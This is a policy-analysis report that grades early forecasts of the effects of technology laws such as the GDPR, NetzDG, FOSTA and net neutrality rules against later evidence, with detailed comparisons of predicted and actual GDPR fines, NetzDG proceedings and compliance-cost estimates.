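# How well early forecasts of the effects of technology regulation held up

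## The laws, the forecasts and how to score them

When a government proposes a law on technology, ministries, economists, consultancies, law firms and campaign groups usually publish estimates of its effects, such as how much firms will spend on compliance, how large the fines will be and whether companies will leave the market. These estimates are forecasts, meaning published, dated statements about a law's effects made before anyone could observe them. Legislators read forecasts while they can still change the law's text, so a bad forecast can do damage even if everybody later forgets it.

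A law works through several steps. A regulator may or may not enforce it, firms spend money to comply, firms and users change what they do, and prices, market shares and investment may then shift. Some effects are unintended. A forecast can be right about one step and badly wrong about the next. Six measures adopted between 2015 and 2023 drew forecasts about every step, and the same kinds of author now publish forecasts about laws on artificial intelligence, such as the EU AI Act.

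### The six laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. The European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, proposed it in January 2012. The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018, according to the European Commission's *Legal framework of EU data protection*. An organisation needs a lawful ground, such as consent, to handle personal data. It must let people see, correct and in some cases delete their data, and it must normally report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Much of the GDPR's substance predates it. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes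 it as an extension of a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were so small. In 2017, for example, the French regulator fined Facebook the maximum it could, which was €150,000.

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet service provider should carry all lawful traffic without blocking some of it or favouring the rest. The US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), made the principle binding in *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015), which took effect on 12 June 2015. The order banned blocking, throttling (deliberate slowing) and paid prioritization (favouring some traffic in return for payment). To support the bans, the FCC reclassified broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which governs telephone-style common carriers, but it waived most Title II provisions and ruled out general price regulation. Under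 new leadership, the FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. Its *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) removed the bans but kept a duty to disclose network practices, and its *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date of Restoring Internet Freedom Order* (2018) set the effective date at 11 June 2018. The FCC brought the bans back in April 2024, but a federal appeals court suspended the new rules and struck them down in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), California, Washington and New York are among the states with their own net neutrality rules.

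Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect on 1 October 2017. Under the Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful content generally within seven days. Those that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish half-yearly reports. The act defined unlawful content using existing offences in the Criminal Code. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2017) gives the maximum fine for a company as €50 million. Networks had three months to set up their complaint procedures, so the effects start in 2018. The EU's Digital Services Act, a broader law on online platforms, began to apply to all platforms in February 2024, and HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024) presents it as replacing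 NetzDG. The German text at lexmea's *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* shows that the sections on reporting and removal have lapsed.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (FOSTA), which became law on 11 April 2018, made an exception to that protection for sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

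Canada's Online News Act received royal assent in June 2023 and came into force that December. It requires the largest search engines and social networks to bargain with Canadian news organisations over payment for the news they make available, with arbitration if the talks fail. A platform can get an exemption by reaching enough agreements on its own.

The EU Digital Markets Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020 and the EU adopted in September 2022, places duties on "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Commission named the first six in September 2023, and their duties began in March 2024. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' and needs a person's consent to combine their data across its services. A gatekeeper that controls a phone's operating system must also allow apps from outside its own store.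 Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches.

### Who made the forecasts

Procedure requires officials to forecast the effects of proposed laws. An impact assessment is the official estimate of a proposed law's costs and benefits, published with the proposal, and shorter versions accompany many national bills. The German Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) put the yearly cost to firms of complying with NetzDG at €28 million, made up of €25 million for handling complaints, €2 million for reports and €1 million for a legal representative in Germany. Germany's "one-in, one-out" rule required the ministry to offset that sum with savings for business elsewhere, which gave it a reason to prefer a low number.

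The FCC needed its forecasts to defend its orders in court. In 2015 it expected its rules to allow "investment and innovation to continue to flourish". Less than three years later it expected removing them to "facilitate critical broadband investment and innovation".

Trade associations that oppose a law often pay economists to model its effects. The arithmetic may be sound, but the funder has a say in the question and sometimes in the assumptions, which together largely determine the result. Consultancies and software vendors have a more direct interest, since many sell help with compliance and alarming figures advertise their services. Law firms have a similar interest, but they can also learn from their clients' files. *Privacy professionals begin to look back at year one of the GDPR* (Chiavetta, 2019) describes a survey that the law firm McDermott Will & Emery released with the Ponemon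 Institute, a research company, in April 2018. Forty percent of respondents expected to comply only after the May deadline. About a year later, the firm's privacy co-chair, Mark Schreiber, expected half of all covered companies to still be working on compliance.

Academics mainly risk their reputations. They tend to forecast mechanisms, for instance that a law will favour firms with a direct relationship to the consumer, and they seldom attach a number or a year. Campaigners and politicians want a bill to pass or fail, and their forecasts are often a single sentence. Petra Sitte, a Left Party member of the Bundestag, predicted as NetzDG passed that most networks would err on the side of deletion. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reports that FOSTA's supporters promised it would help police and prosecutors. A forecaster's stake in the outcome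 is a good reason to check the forecast closely, but the grade depends only on what happened.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

Scoring a forecast requires a date, a quantity or at least a direction, a time window, and an observable outcome. Many forecasts lack one of these.

Hoofnagle and his co-authors predicted that under the GDPR companies "will file many more notices of security incidents". They were right, but their paper came out in 2019, and one of its footnotes already reports that breach notices to the British regulator had quadrupled, so on that point they were describing an early result. Their prediction of a long tussle between regulators and companies such as Google and Facebook was still about the future.

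The time window for scoring a forecast matters because laws work slowly. Congress set one for FOSTA by ordering the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study the resulting lawsuits and restitution orders after three years. The GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) reported that federal prosecutors had used the new crime once, so the promised boost had not shown up in federal prosecutions under the act by then. Prosecutors explained that the law was new and that other statutes already served them well. They might use it more over ten years as it becomes familiar, but not if the other statutes continue to meet their needs.

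Where a forecast contains a number, the basic measure is the ratio of forecast to outcome:

ratio = predicted quantity ÷ observed quantity

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, 10 means a tenfold overestimate, and 0.1 means a tenfold underestimate. Each forecast then gets one of four grades.

- Accurate: the ratio lies between about 0.75 and 1.25, or the outcome falls inside the range the author gave. A forecast of direction alone is accurate if the direction was right, which is a much easier test to pass.
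- Right direction but wrong size: the law moved the quantity the way the author expected, by a clearly different amount. The grade covers a ratio of 1.5 as well as one of 500, so it means little without the ratio beside it.
- Wrong: the quantity moved the other way, or the predicted event did not happen within the window.
- Untestable: one of the four requirements is missing, or a condition on which the forecast depended never came about.

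In an invented example, a country passes a law requiring its 4,000 online shops to check every seller's identity. The year before it takes effect, a consultancy working for the shops' trade association predicts that the average shop will spend an extra €40,000 in the first year, or €160 million in total. A later survey shows that average spending on checks rose from €5,000 to €25,000. The actual increase was therefore €20,000 a shop, or €80 million in total, and the ratio of forecast to actual is 2.

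However, fraud was getting worse everywhere, and some of the increase would have happened anyway. In a neighbouring country with no such law, the average shop's spending rose from €5,000 to €9,000. The law's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the law. Difference-in-differences estimates that effect by subtracting the change in a similar group the law doesn't cover from the change in the group it does. Here that gives €20,000 minus €4,000, or €16,000 a shop and €64 million in total, which raises the consultancy's ratio to 2.5. The method assumes that spending would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the law, and nobody can observe whether that is true.

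| Invented forecast | Estimated effect | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy: shops will spend €160 million | €64 million | 2.5 | Right direction but wrong size |
| Ministry: shops will spend €60 million | €64 million | 0.94 | Accurate |
| Trade association: the law will close one shop in ten within a year | No more closures than in the neighbouring country | None, since the effect is zero | Wrong |
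| Campaign group: the law will restore trust in online shopping | No date and no agreed measure | None | Untestable |

### Four difficulties

Many forecasts are conditional, meaning they apply only if something else happens, such as firms failing to comply. Most of the large GDPR fine figures that circulated before 2018 were of this kind. If the condition is not met, the forecast can't be tested. But if the author's headline left the condition out, the headline is an unconditional forecast and should be graded as one.

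A forecast's arithmetic can also depend on unstated conditions. The German ministry expected about 25,000 users a year to take a failed NetzDG complaint to the Federal Office of Justice, reasoning that 5 percent of unsuccessful complainants would do so. But 25,000 is 5 percent of 500,000, the ministry's minimum estimate of *all* complaints. The calculation works only if the networks reject every complaint or receive many more complaints than the minimum.

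Laws also change between draft and adoption. The ministry's €2 million estimate was for its March 2017 draft, under which up to ten networks would each file four reports a year at €50,000 per report. The Bundestag then halved the number of reports, which would reduce the total to €1 million at the same unit price. Comparing the original figure with actual spending would therefore count parliament's change as the ministry's error. The draft also required networks to remove every copy of an unlawful post and set a seven-day limit with no exceptions. The adopted act dropped the duty on copies and allowed exceptions to the limit, and The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression think tank, also describes the final rules as more flexible. A warning about mass deletion made in April 2017 was therefore about a stricter law than the one Germany adopted. Sitte gave her warning at the final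 vote, so it was about the adopted version. The GDPR's maximum fine, by contrast, rose from 2 percent of turnover in the 2012 proposal to 4 percent in the final text.

The hardest part of scoring these forecasts is working out what would have happened without the change in regulation. *Net Neutrality*, a Stanford policy brief by Rosston (January 2018), gave no weight to either side's claims about broadband investment under the 2015 rules. Rosston argued that two years of data could not separate the effect of the rules from everything else that had changed, and that some of the spending in 2015 and 2016 probably reflected older decisions, because companies plan large investments far ahead. The same objection applies to the repeal. The FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* web page promised "better, faster and cheaper" internet access, but Rosston points out that speeds had risen substantially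 over 20 years of broadband under a variety of regulations, so a simple before-and-after comparison would very likely have confirmed the "faster" part whatever the FCC did.

A law's effect can be hard to measure even with a comparison group. Large firms pass GDPR duties on to their suppliers by contract, as Hoofnagle and his co-authors describe, so companies outside the EU changed their practices as well, and a comparison with them will tend to understate the effect. Not all compliance spending should be attributed to the GDPR either, because a firm that had ignored the 1995 directive and caught up in 2018 spent part of that money on meeting the older requirements.

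Finally, people remember dramatic predictions and tend to forget dull ones, whether right or wrong. Rosston subtitled his brief "Changing Regulations Won't Kill the Internet" because others had been saying that they would, but few people repeat the German ministry's estimate of €1 million for legal representatives. Another little-remembered forecast comes from the McDermott survey, in which companies ranked the right to be forgotten, the duty to delete a person's data on request, as their second-riskiest GDPR obligation. Schreiber said a year later that it had hardly featured in the requests his firm saw. A record made up of famous predictions will look worse than the whole body of forecasts probably was, because extreme claims are more likely to become famous and more likely to be wrong.

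This report scores forecasts that have a dated text, an identifiable author and some later evidence to compare them with, along with a few untestable ones that influenced the debate. They are not a random sample, because no complete register of predictions about laws exists, and the selection leans towards official documents and claims large enough to attract the press. The share of wrong forecasts here therefore does not estimate how often such forecasts fail in general. Comparisons between kinds of forecaster are suggestive at best. The individual cases are more dependable evidence, and it is often possible to identify the assumption that produced the error.

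## Predicted and actual fines

Fines are the easiest effect of a law to check because regulators publish most of them. They were also the subject of the most repeated GDPR forecasts. In the spring of 2017, a year before the regulation applied, two consultancies and a security company each published an estimate. All three started from past data breaches (incidents in which an organisation loses personal data or lets outsiders get at it) and assumed fines at or near the maximum the law allows.

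### £5 billion a year for the FTSE 100

The largest figure appeared in *FTSE 100 Companies Could Face Up to £5 Billion a Year*, a press release that the management consultancy Oliver Wyman issued on 22 May 2017. From the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, Oliver Wyman picked those that dealt with many customers and had suffered a known breach in the previous five years. It added up 4 percent of each one's worldwide turnover for 2015, which came to £25 billion, and divided by five.

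The calculation works only if every breach is an infringement, regulators fine every infringement, and every fine reaches the ceiling. The GDPR requires none of this. A company can lose data to hackers without having broken the law, and a regulator can respond to an infringement with a warning or an order. Any fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", as the data protection expert Rowenna Fielding pointed out later that year in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fine Time*. The same article explains that an organisation that fails in its own duties generally faces a lower tier of fines, capped at €10 million or 2 percent of turnover, so Oliver Wyman may have used double the relevant maximum.

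### €4.7 billion for banks

Three weeks later Consult Hyperion, an electronic payments consultancy, published *GDPR* (2017), a forecast for European banks. AllClear ID, a company that sells help with responding to data breaches, commissioned the paper, which urged banks to prepare that kind of help in advance. The paper includes its calculations, so readers can reproduce the total.

The consultants sorted banks into three tiers: the 32 EU banks among the world's hundred largest, 75 others big enough for the European Central Bank to class as significant, and about 5,000 smaller ones. They found 27 breaches at the 32 largest banks over ten years, a little over 8 percent per bank per year, and applied the same 8 percent to the second tier. For the third tier, they started with the roughly 514 verified breaches a year at financial firms worldwide and assigned a quarter of them, about 128, to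 the EU because it had about a quarter of the world's banks. Subtracting the breaches already assigned to the larger banks left about 120 a year for the smaller ones.

| Tier | Breaches a year | Average fine | Fines in year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 largest banks | 32 × 8% = 2.56 | €260 million (2% of median revenue) | €666 million |
| 75 significant banks | 75 × 8% = 6 | €48 million (2% of median revenue) | €288 million |
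| About 5,000 smaller banks | About 120 | €5 million (assumed) | €600 million |
| Total | About 128 | | €1,554 million |

The total for three such years is €4,662 million. One sentence in the paper treats the breaches at large and significant banks as a three-year count instead of an annual one, which would make the total far too high. But the table is supported by the annual 8 percent rate and by a press release from AllClear ID (2017) with a count of 384 breaches over three years, or 128 a year.

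Consult Hyperion called its forecast "conservative", partly because it used 2 percent of revenue instead of 4. Its press release, reproduced in Global Security Mag as *Consult Hyperion forecasts banks to face fines totalling €4.7bn* (2017), described 2 percent as the lower end of the scale, but 2 percent is the maximum fine in the lower tier. The consultants acknowledged in the appendix that regulators had wide discretion and had to take a bank's precautions into account, but they ignored that discretion in their calculations. Their only basis for the €5 million for smaller banks, which makes up almost 40 percent of the total, was the banks' small size.

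The assumption that every breach leads to a fine inflated the total even more. Inside Privacy reports that organisations notified the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), of about 14,000 breaches in the GDPR's first year, and that only 0.5 percent led the ICO to impose a measure. If regulators had fined 0.5 percent of Consult Hyperion's breaches at the firm's own average amounts, the three-year total would have been about €23 million. That share is probably too low for banks, since many of the 14,000 incidents were presumably minor and the consultants counted only verified breaches. Even at ten times that share, the total would have been €233 million.

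### Seventy-nine times higher

The third estimate came from NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in May 2017. According to Decision Marketing's *ICO's 2016 fines would rocket to £69m under GDPR*, NCC took the fines the ICO issued in 2015 and 2016 under the old law, which had a maximum of £500,000. It assigned each case to a GDPR tier based on the size of the fine relative to that maximum, then estimated the maximum fine in that tier. By this method, the 2016 fines would have risen from £880,500 to £69 million, or 79 times as much, and the 2015 fines from £1 million to £35 million.

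Most of the 2016 figure came from one company. The ICO had fined the telecoms firm TalkTalk £400,000 after hackers took customers' data, and Tech Monitor reports that NCC put the equivalent GDPR fine at £59 million. Without TalkTalk, about £480,000 of fines becomes roughly £10 million, about 21 times as much. The multiple therefore depended heavily on whether the ICO happened to fine a large company that year. Decision Marketing's *GDPR countdown fuels warning of 4,500% rise in fines* reported that a second firm, the data specialist Alchemetrics, repeated the exercise with fines from May 2016 to May 2017 and predicted a rise of 4,500 percent.

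That August, Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, wrote in the blog post *GDPR* that predictions which "simply scale up penalties" from the old law were "nonsense". She called it scaremongering to suggest that maximum fines would become the norm, and said that her office, the ICO, had closed 17,300 cases in the previous year and issued fines in 16 of them.

### What regulators imposed and collected

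Law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts the total of published fines in the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein at €7.1 billion between 25 May 2018 and 10 January 2026. The total leaves out confidential fines and fines overturned on appeal, and the French figure includes some fines under other privacy laws.

Regulators imposed only about £100 million (€117 million) in fines across all sectors in the first 18 months, according to ITPro's *Data protection fines hit £100m during first 18 months of GDPR*, and the ICO accounted for just €320,000 of that. European fines totalled about €1.2 billion in each of 2024 and 2025. Subtracting these amounts from the €7.1 billion total leaves about €4.6 billion for the roughly four years in between, or a little over €1 billion a year.

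The ten largest fines add up to about €4.6 billion, or 64 percent of the total. Nine of the ten were against big technology companies. The largest was €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, issued eight of the ten. In all, it imposed €4.04 billion, or 57 percent of the total. The UK total was only €90 million, or about £79 million, for all organisations over more than seven and a half years.

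RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reports that, by early 2026, the Irish regulator had received only €20 million of its €4.04 billion in fines, or about 0.5 percent, because of legal challenges. More than half of all GDPR fines by value across Europe were therefore still unpaid. The forecasts were about fines that companies would face, so the amounts imposed are the right comparison, but the forecasts would have been even less accurate as a guide to cash payments.

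### Ratios for the same firms and period

UK fines average about £10.4 million a year. Oliver Wyman's forecast of £5 billion for the FTSE 100 is 480 times that, even though the UK total covers every organisation in the country. Regulators elsewhere can fine British groups too, but if they had fined FTSE 100 companies ten times as much as the ICO fined everybody, the forecast would still be about 48 times the fines. All the fines in Europe, on every kind of organisation, averaged under €1 billion a year, about a sixth of what Oliver Wyman forecast for the FTSE 100 alone.

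British Airways, whose parent company is in the FTSE 100, is one firm whose maximum and actual fines can be compared. Hackers stole its customers' payment details in 2018. DIGIT put the maximum fine at £500 million, the kind of figure Oliver Wyman's method produces. According to DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, the ICO first proposed £183.4 million, or 1.5 percent of turnover, and cut it to £20 million in October 2020 after hearing the airline's case. That remains the largest fine the ICO has imposed under the GDPR, and the maximum was 25 times as large. Assuming the maximum fine therefore explains an overestimate of about 25 times even where a large fine followed. Much of the remaining gap arises because most breaches led to no fine.

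The first 18 months give the cleanest test of Consult Hyperion's forecast. Half of its three-year forecast for fines on banks is €2.33 billion, but fines in all sectors came to about €117 million in that time. That is less than half of what it expected a single large bank to pay for one breach. Banks can only have paid part of the €117 million, so the forecast for the period was at least about 20 times the actual fines on banks.

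| Forecast | Predicted | Observed | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Wyman, May 2017 | £5 billion a year, FTSE 100 | £10.4 million a year, all UK organisations | About 480 | Right direction but wrong size |
| Consult Hyperion, June 2017 | €2.33 billion in 18 months, EU banks | Under €117 million, all sectors | At least 20 | Right direction but wrong size |
| NCC Group, May 2017 | £69 million a year, UK | £10.4 million a year, UK | 6.6 | Right direction but wrong size |
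| Denham, August 2017 | Maximum fines will not become the norm in the UK | Largest fine was 4 percent of the firm's maximum | None | Accurate |

NCC's forecast was the closest of the three, and it correctly predicted that fines would rise. UK fines rose to about 12 times NCC's 2016 figure, so the regulator was fair to call the method "nonsense" but too dismissive about the scale of the change. The gap between predicted and actual fines was smaller still in the ICO's most expensive recent year. Bridewell's *New Research Finds Value of ICO Monetary Penalties up by 370%*, a security company's count of all ICO penalties, gives £21.7 million for 2025, a predicted-to-actual ratio of 3.2, but only £2.5 million for 2024.

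### Size, timing or target

The consultancies got all three wrong, but their error about the target matters most and is easy to miss. By the 2020s regulators were imposing more than €1 billion in fines a year, close to the €1.55 billion that Consult Hyperion had forecast for banks. Someone who remembered only that consultants had predicted "billions in fines" might well conclude that they were right but a little early.

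Consult Hyperion expected about eight fines averaging €260 million on Europe's largest banks within three years. By January 2026 regulators had imposed eight fines above €260 million, at least seven of them on big technology firms. The largest fines also had little to do with stolen data. Meta received the largest for sending personal data to the United States without adequate protection, and TikTok received the third-largest for doing the same with China. These were business decisions, and nobody could have predicted them from a list of past breaches.

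The consultancies probably used breaches because they were the only incidents anyone had counted. Hoofnagle and his co-authors had no such data and gave no figure, but they expected a long fight between regulators and companies such as Google and Facebook. They were right about the companies and, given how little of its fines Ireland has collected, about the length of the fight.

Timing explains less of the difference between predicted and actual fines. Waiting longer brings the European total nearer to the forecasts, but it doesn't bring the FTSE 100 forecast any closer to being met, because UK fines have stayed small. DLA Piper describes an open letter of November 2025 in which more than seventy civil liberties groups, academics and privacy advocates asked Parliament to investigate a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO.

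### The defence that the forecasts were conditional

Oliver Wyman's £5 billion figure was far too high as an estimate of what would happen, which is how the annual average encourages people to read it. The wording was literally correct. Oliver Wyman wrote that companies "could face" fines of "up to" £5 billion "if they don't comply", and £10 million is within that limit. However, "up to £50 billion" would have been just as true. The figure is more useful as a ceiling, for a company that wants to know its worst case.

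The condition that firms fail to comply is an even weaker defense of the forecasts, because it was partly met and fines near the maximum did not follow. Many firms were not ready in May 2018, and Schreiber estimated that half of covered companies were still working on compliance a year later. British Airways met the condition in full, since the ICO found that it had broken the law, but it paid 4 percent of its maximum fine.

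The forecast also quickly lost its qualifications. Oliver Wyman's headline kept "up to" but dropped "if they don't comply". Consultancy.uk's *GDPR could cost FTSE 100 companies £5 billion in fines* (August 2017) opened by warning that businesses globally could be "stung by around £5 billion" a year, which presented a maximum as an approximate figure and applied an estimate for a hundred British companies to businesses worldwide. The site lists Oliver Wyman as a partner.

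Consult Hyperion has a weaker claim to the defence that its forecast was conditional. Its executive summary told banks that they "can expect" fines of about €4,662 million. The summary later says that the fines are not inevitable, and the conclusion adds that banks face them if they take no proactive steps. But the main forecast has no such condition and the paper repeats it twice in the margin, so it should be graded as unconditional.

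### Practitioners who expected less

People who dealt regularly with the regulator made more accurate predictions, at least for the UK. In late 2017 someone sent Infosecurity Magazine a spreadsheet showing that a 4 percent fine would wipe out the annual profit of 34 of the FTSE 100 companies. Fielding replied that such fines were not going to happen in the UK. Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection Officers, thought them highly unlikely in all but the most exceptional cases. Gavin Millard of the security company Tenable liked the research but said FTSE 100 companies would never face such penalties. In Kobie's *Don't panic over GDPR*, an adviser named Sloan predicted that the ICO would not start pursuing companies the day after the deadline, because it lacked the resources.

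All of these forecasts were accurate for the UK. The forecasters were predicting a regulator's behaviour and had evidence about it, since the ICO rarely issued fines and had never imposed its old maximum. Vicki Gavin, compliance director at The Economist Group, also explained why the ceiling was a poor guide to the typical fine. In Gavin's view, legislators set it high so that no company could calculate that breaking the law would be cheaper than obeying it.

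The practitioners had an easier task, since "rare" and "unlikely" cover many outcomes and their knowledge was local. The ICO called fines a last resort, but in October 2017 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines against treating them that way, as the law firm Kingsley Napley noted at the time. Enforcement did diverge, and the UK accounts for just over 1 percent of all GDPR fines by value. The practitioners' advice would have been badly wrong for Meta in Ireland.

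### The German forecast of complaints and proceedings

The German government also had to forecast enforcement when it proposed NetzDG, the law on unlawful content in social networks. It needed the forecast to decide how many staff to hire at the Federal Office of Justice, which is responsible for fines under the act, and it had no reason to alarm anybody.

The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), the bill of May 2017, predicted that only 500 of the 25,000 reports a year described earlier would lead to fine proceedings. The 25,000 reports were 5 percent of 500,000 complaints, and most were expected to be unfounded. The bill added up to 20 proceedings a year over the networks' published reports, and estimated that the work would take 39.5 posts and cost €3.7 million a year in staff.

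The Office received 684 individual complaints in 2018 and 518 in 2019, according to a later Bundestag paper. The forecast was 37 times the 2018 figure and 48 times the 2019 figure, so it was right about the direction but wrong about the size.

The drafters' estimate of at least 500,000 complaints a year held up. Twitter counted about 265,000 in the first half of 2018 and YouTube about 215,000, so the networks passed that minimum in little more than six months. The drafters overestimated the share of complaints that would reach the Office, which they put at 5 percent without citing a source. If the half-year figures are doubled, the actual share was less than one in a thousand. Few users seem to have thought it worth writing to a federal agency about a post that a network had refused to remove.

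The forecast of proceedings, however, was almost right. In October 2018, the government told parliament in answer to a question that 348 proceedings were pending on 30 September. The forecast of 500 a year implies 375 by that date, about 1.1 times the actual number, which counts as accurate. Two errors had cancelled out, because far fewer people complained than the drafters expected, but their complaints were much better founded. The government acknowledged that it had been wrong to assume that most reports would be unsubstantiated. The comparison is rough, because the 348 include cases that the Office opened on its own initiative and exclude any that it had already closed. The forecast was probably less accurate for 2019, when nearly all of the 518 complaints would have had to lead to proceedings to reach 500.

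The members of parliament asked whether the government would cut the posts, given that complaints were at about 2 percent of the expected volume. The government refused, saying that each case took a great deal of time. By then parliament had approved 32 posts and the Office had filled 25.5 of them. The staffing estimate looks reasonable beside these figures, but they don't independently confirm it, because the government already had the same forecast when it set the budget.

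Few proceedings led to large fines in the early years. In July 2019 the Office fined Facebook €2 million, 4 percent of the €50 million maximum (Basic Thinking, 2019). The fine was still not final when the government evaluated the act the following year. The drafters had forecast 500 proceedings a year over the handling of complaints and no more than 20 over the published reports, but the Office fined Facebook over a report. According to the government's evaluation in a Bundestag paper, Facebook had two ways to flag a post but counted only the complaints made through its special NetzDG form. It reported 1,704 complaints for the first half of 2018, while Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000.

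## Predicted and actual costs of complying with the GDPR

Complying with the GDPR probably costs organisations more in total than fines do, because millions of them spend money on compliance, while regulators have fined only a tiny share of those that handle personal data. Compliance costs are also much harder to check than fines, because firms don't publish them and many never calculate them. Three forecasts of these costs appeared in 2012 and 2013, while the GDPR was still a draft. The European Commission expected businesses to save money, the UK Ministry of Justice expected a moderate cost, and a team of economists funded by Google expected small firms to face new costs of up to 40 percent of their IT budgets.

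### The Commission's saving of €2.3 billion a year

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment*, published with the draft law in January 2012, predicted savings almost entirely from replacing 27 national data protection laws with one. A firm with branches in several countries would no longer have to adapt to each country's rules.

The Commission started with the EU's 21 million firms outside finance. It had consulted 383 small and medium-sized firms, of which 36 percent had a privacy policy on their website and 48 percent had at some time told people how their data was used. From these figures it estimated that about 42 percent of all firms, or 8.8 million, bore the costs of data protection law. Retail surveys suggested that 21 percent of firms sold to consumers in other EU countries, and the Commission assumed that half of those had an establishment there, which left about 926,000. For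 each extra country, it assumed that such a firm would need ten hours of legal advice at €250 an hour, €2,000 of translation and ten hours of clerical work at €50 an hour. This came to €5,000 per country every five years, or €1,000 a year.

The total was €2.91 billion a year. The figure matches exactly if 88,000 firms each had one extra country, 265,000 had two and 573,000 had four. The Commission then allowed for a second saving and for some new paperwork, and its unit costs reproduce the headline figure:

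| Change | Calculation | Saving or cost, € million a year |
|---|---|---|
| One law instead of 27 | €1,000 per extra country, 926,000 firms | +2,911 |
| No more routine registration with regulators | 650,000 registrations at €200 | +130 |
| Proving compliance | €200 every three years, 8.8 million firms | −582 |
| Clearer privacy information | €100 once, 8.8 million firms, spread over five years | −176 |
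| Reporting data breaches | 1,000 extra reports at €20,000 | −20 |
| Net saving | | +2,263 |

The annex to the assessment gives a lower net saving of €1.56 billion. The difference almost exactly matches the effect of counting the €882 million cost of clearer privacy information in one year instead of spreading it over five.

Almost four-fifths of the European Commission's €2.91 billion estimate depends on there being 573,000 firms with establishments in at least four other EU countries, which is hard to believe. One of the two surveys behind the 21 percent figure covered only companies with more than ten employees, but the Commission applied the result to smaller ones, which make up the great majority of European firms. It also assumed that the new law would remove the whole cost of national differences. In September 2011, an internal review board asked for a "clear and robust" basis for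 the estimates in the draft of the Commission's *Impact Assessment on Reform of Personal Data Protection in the EU* (2011), and the Commission reworked them before publication.

### The British government's net cost

The British government wanted a directive, which would have left member states more freedom than a regulation. It published its own assessment in November 2012. The Ministry of Justice's *Government response to Justice Select Committee's opinion* (2013) puts the net cost to the UK at £100 million to £360 million a year. Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ* reports that the ministry forecast £370 million of costs and £150 million of benefits for 2016–17, when it expected the law to start.

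Hunton's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals*, from a law firm, lists the main costs:

- £160 million for data protection officers, who supervise an organisation's compliance
- £90 million for reporting breaches
- £80 million for data protection impact assessments, which examine the privacy risks of a project before it starts
- £30 million for demonstrating compliance

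Some of these figures were little more than guesses with wide ranges. The ministry thought that data protection officers for small firms alone could cost £30 million to £180 million, depending on the officers' contracted hours. It also predicted that people would ask to see their data 25 to 40 percent more often once firms could no longer charge a fee, which would cost the 4,600 businesses that already received many requests £12 million to £37 million a year.

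### Why one forecast was a saving and the other a cost

The Commission's forecast saving of €2.3 billion counted only what private firms spend on "information obligations", which are duties to give information to a regulator or an individual. An annex to the impact assessment excluded all other compliance costs. Elsewhere in the assessment, the Commission estimated that data protection officers would cost large companies €320 million a year and that one data protection impact assessment would cost between €14,000 and €149,000, but it subtracted neither from the saving. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) does describe the saving as "purely in terms of administrative burden", but that qualification was easy to miss. Helen Grant, the British justice minister, made the omission a main objection, according to Out-Law News' *Businesses would face extra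 costs, not make savings from data protection reforms*. Her ministry included the other duties and the costs to regulators, public bodies and charities.

In *Summary and conclusions*, SIRA Consulting forecast that administrative costs for businesses in the Netherlands would fall from €1.73 million to €1.49 million a year, while other compliance costs would rise from €71 million to between €1.12 billion and €1.47 billion. A forecast that counted only administrative costs would have shown a small saving instead of an increase of more than €1 billion.

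The ministry and the Commission also disagreed about facts. The ministry pointed out that the EU had only 42,000 large businesses, and it cited evidence from a small business federation that smaller firms were less likely to face costs from differing national laws. It also thought the Commission's estimate of 1,000 extra breach reports a year was far too low, since surveys suggested that 45 percent of large British companies and 11 percent of small ones had at least one breach a year.

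The Commission counted the cost of new duties only for the 42 percent of firms that already seemed to follow the law, leaving out the other 12 million. This may be its most important assumption, and neither objection addresses it. Any of the omitted firms that began to comply because of the GDPR's higher fines would have had to pay to meet the requirements of the 1995 directive as well as the new duties.

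### The estimate for small firms

*The Impact of the Data Protection Regulation in the E.U* (Christensen, Colciago and colleagues, 2013) estimated that the average small or medium-sized firm would pay €3,000 to €7,200 more a year, depending on its industry, or 16 to 40 percent of its IT budget. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, paid for the study. The economists estimated costs for each article of the draft regulation, using the Commission's figures where they existed and replacing those they thought too low. They also used the results to model the effects on jobs and the number of firms.

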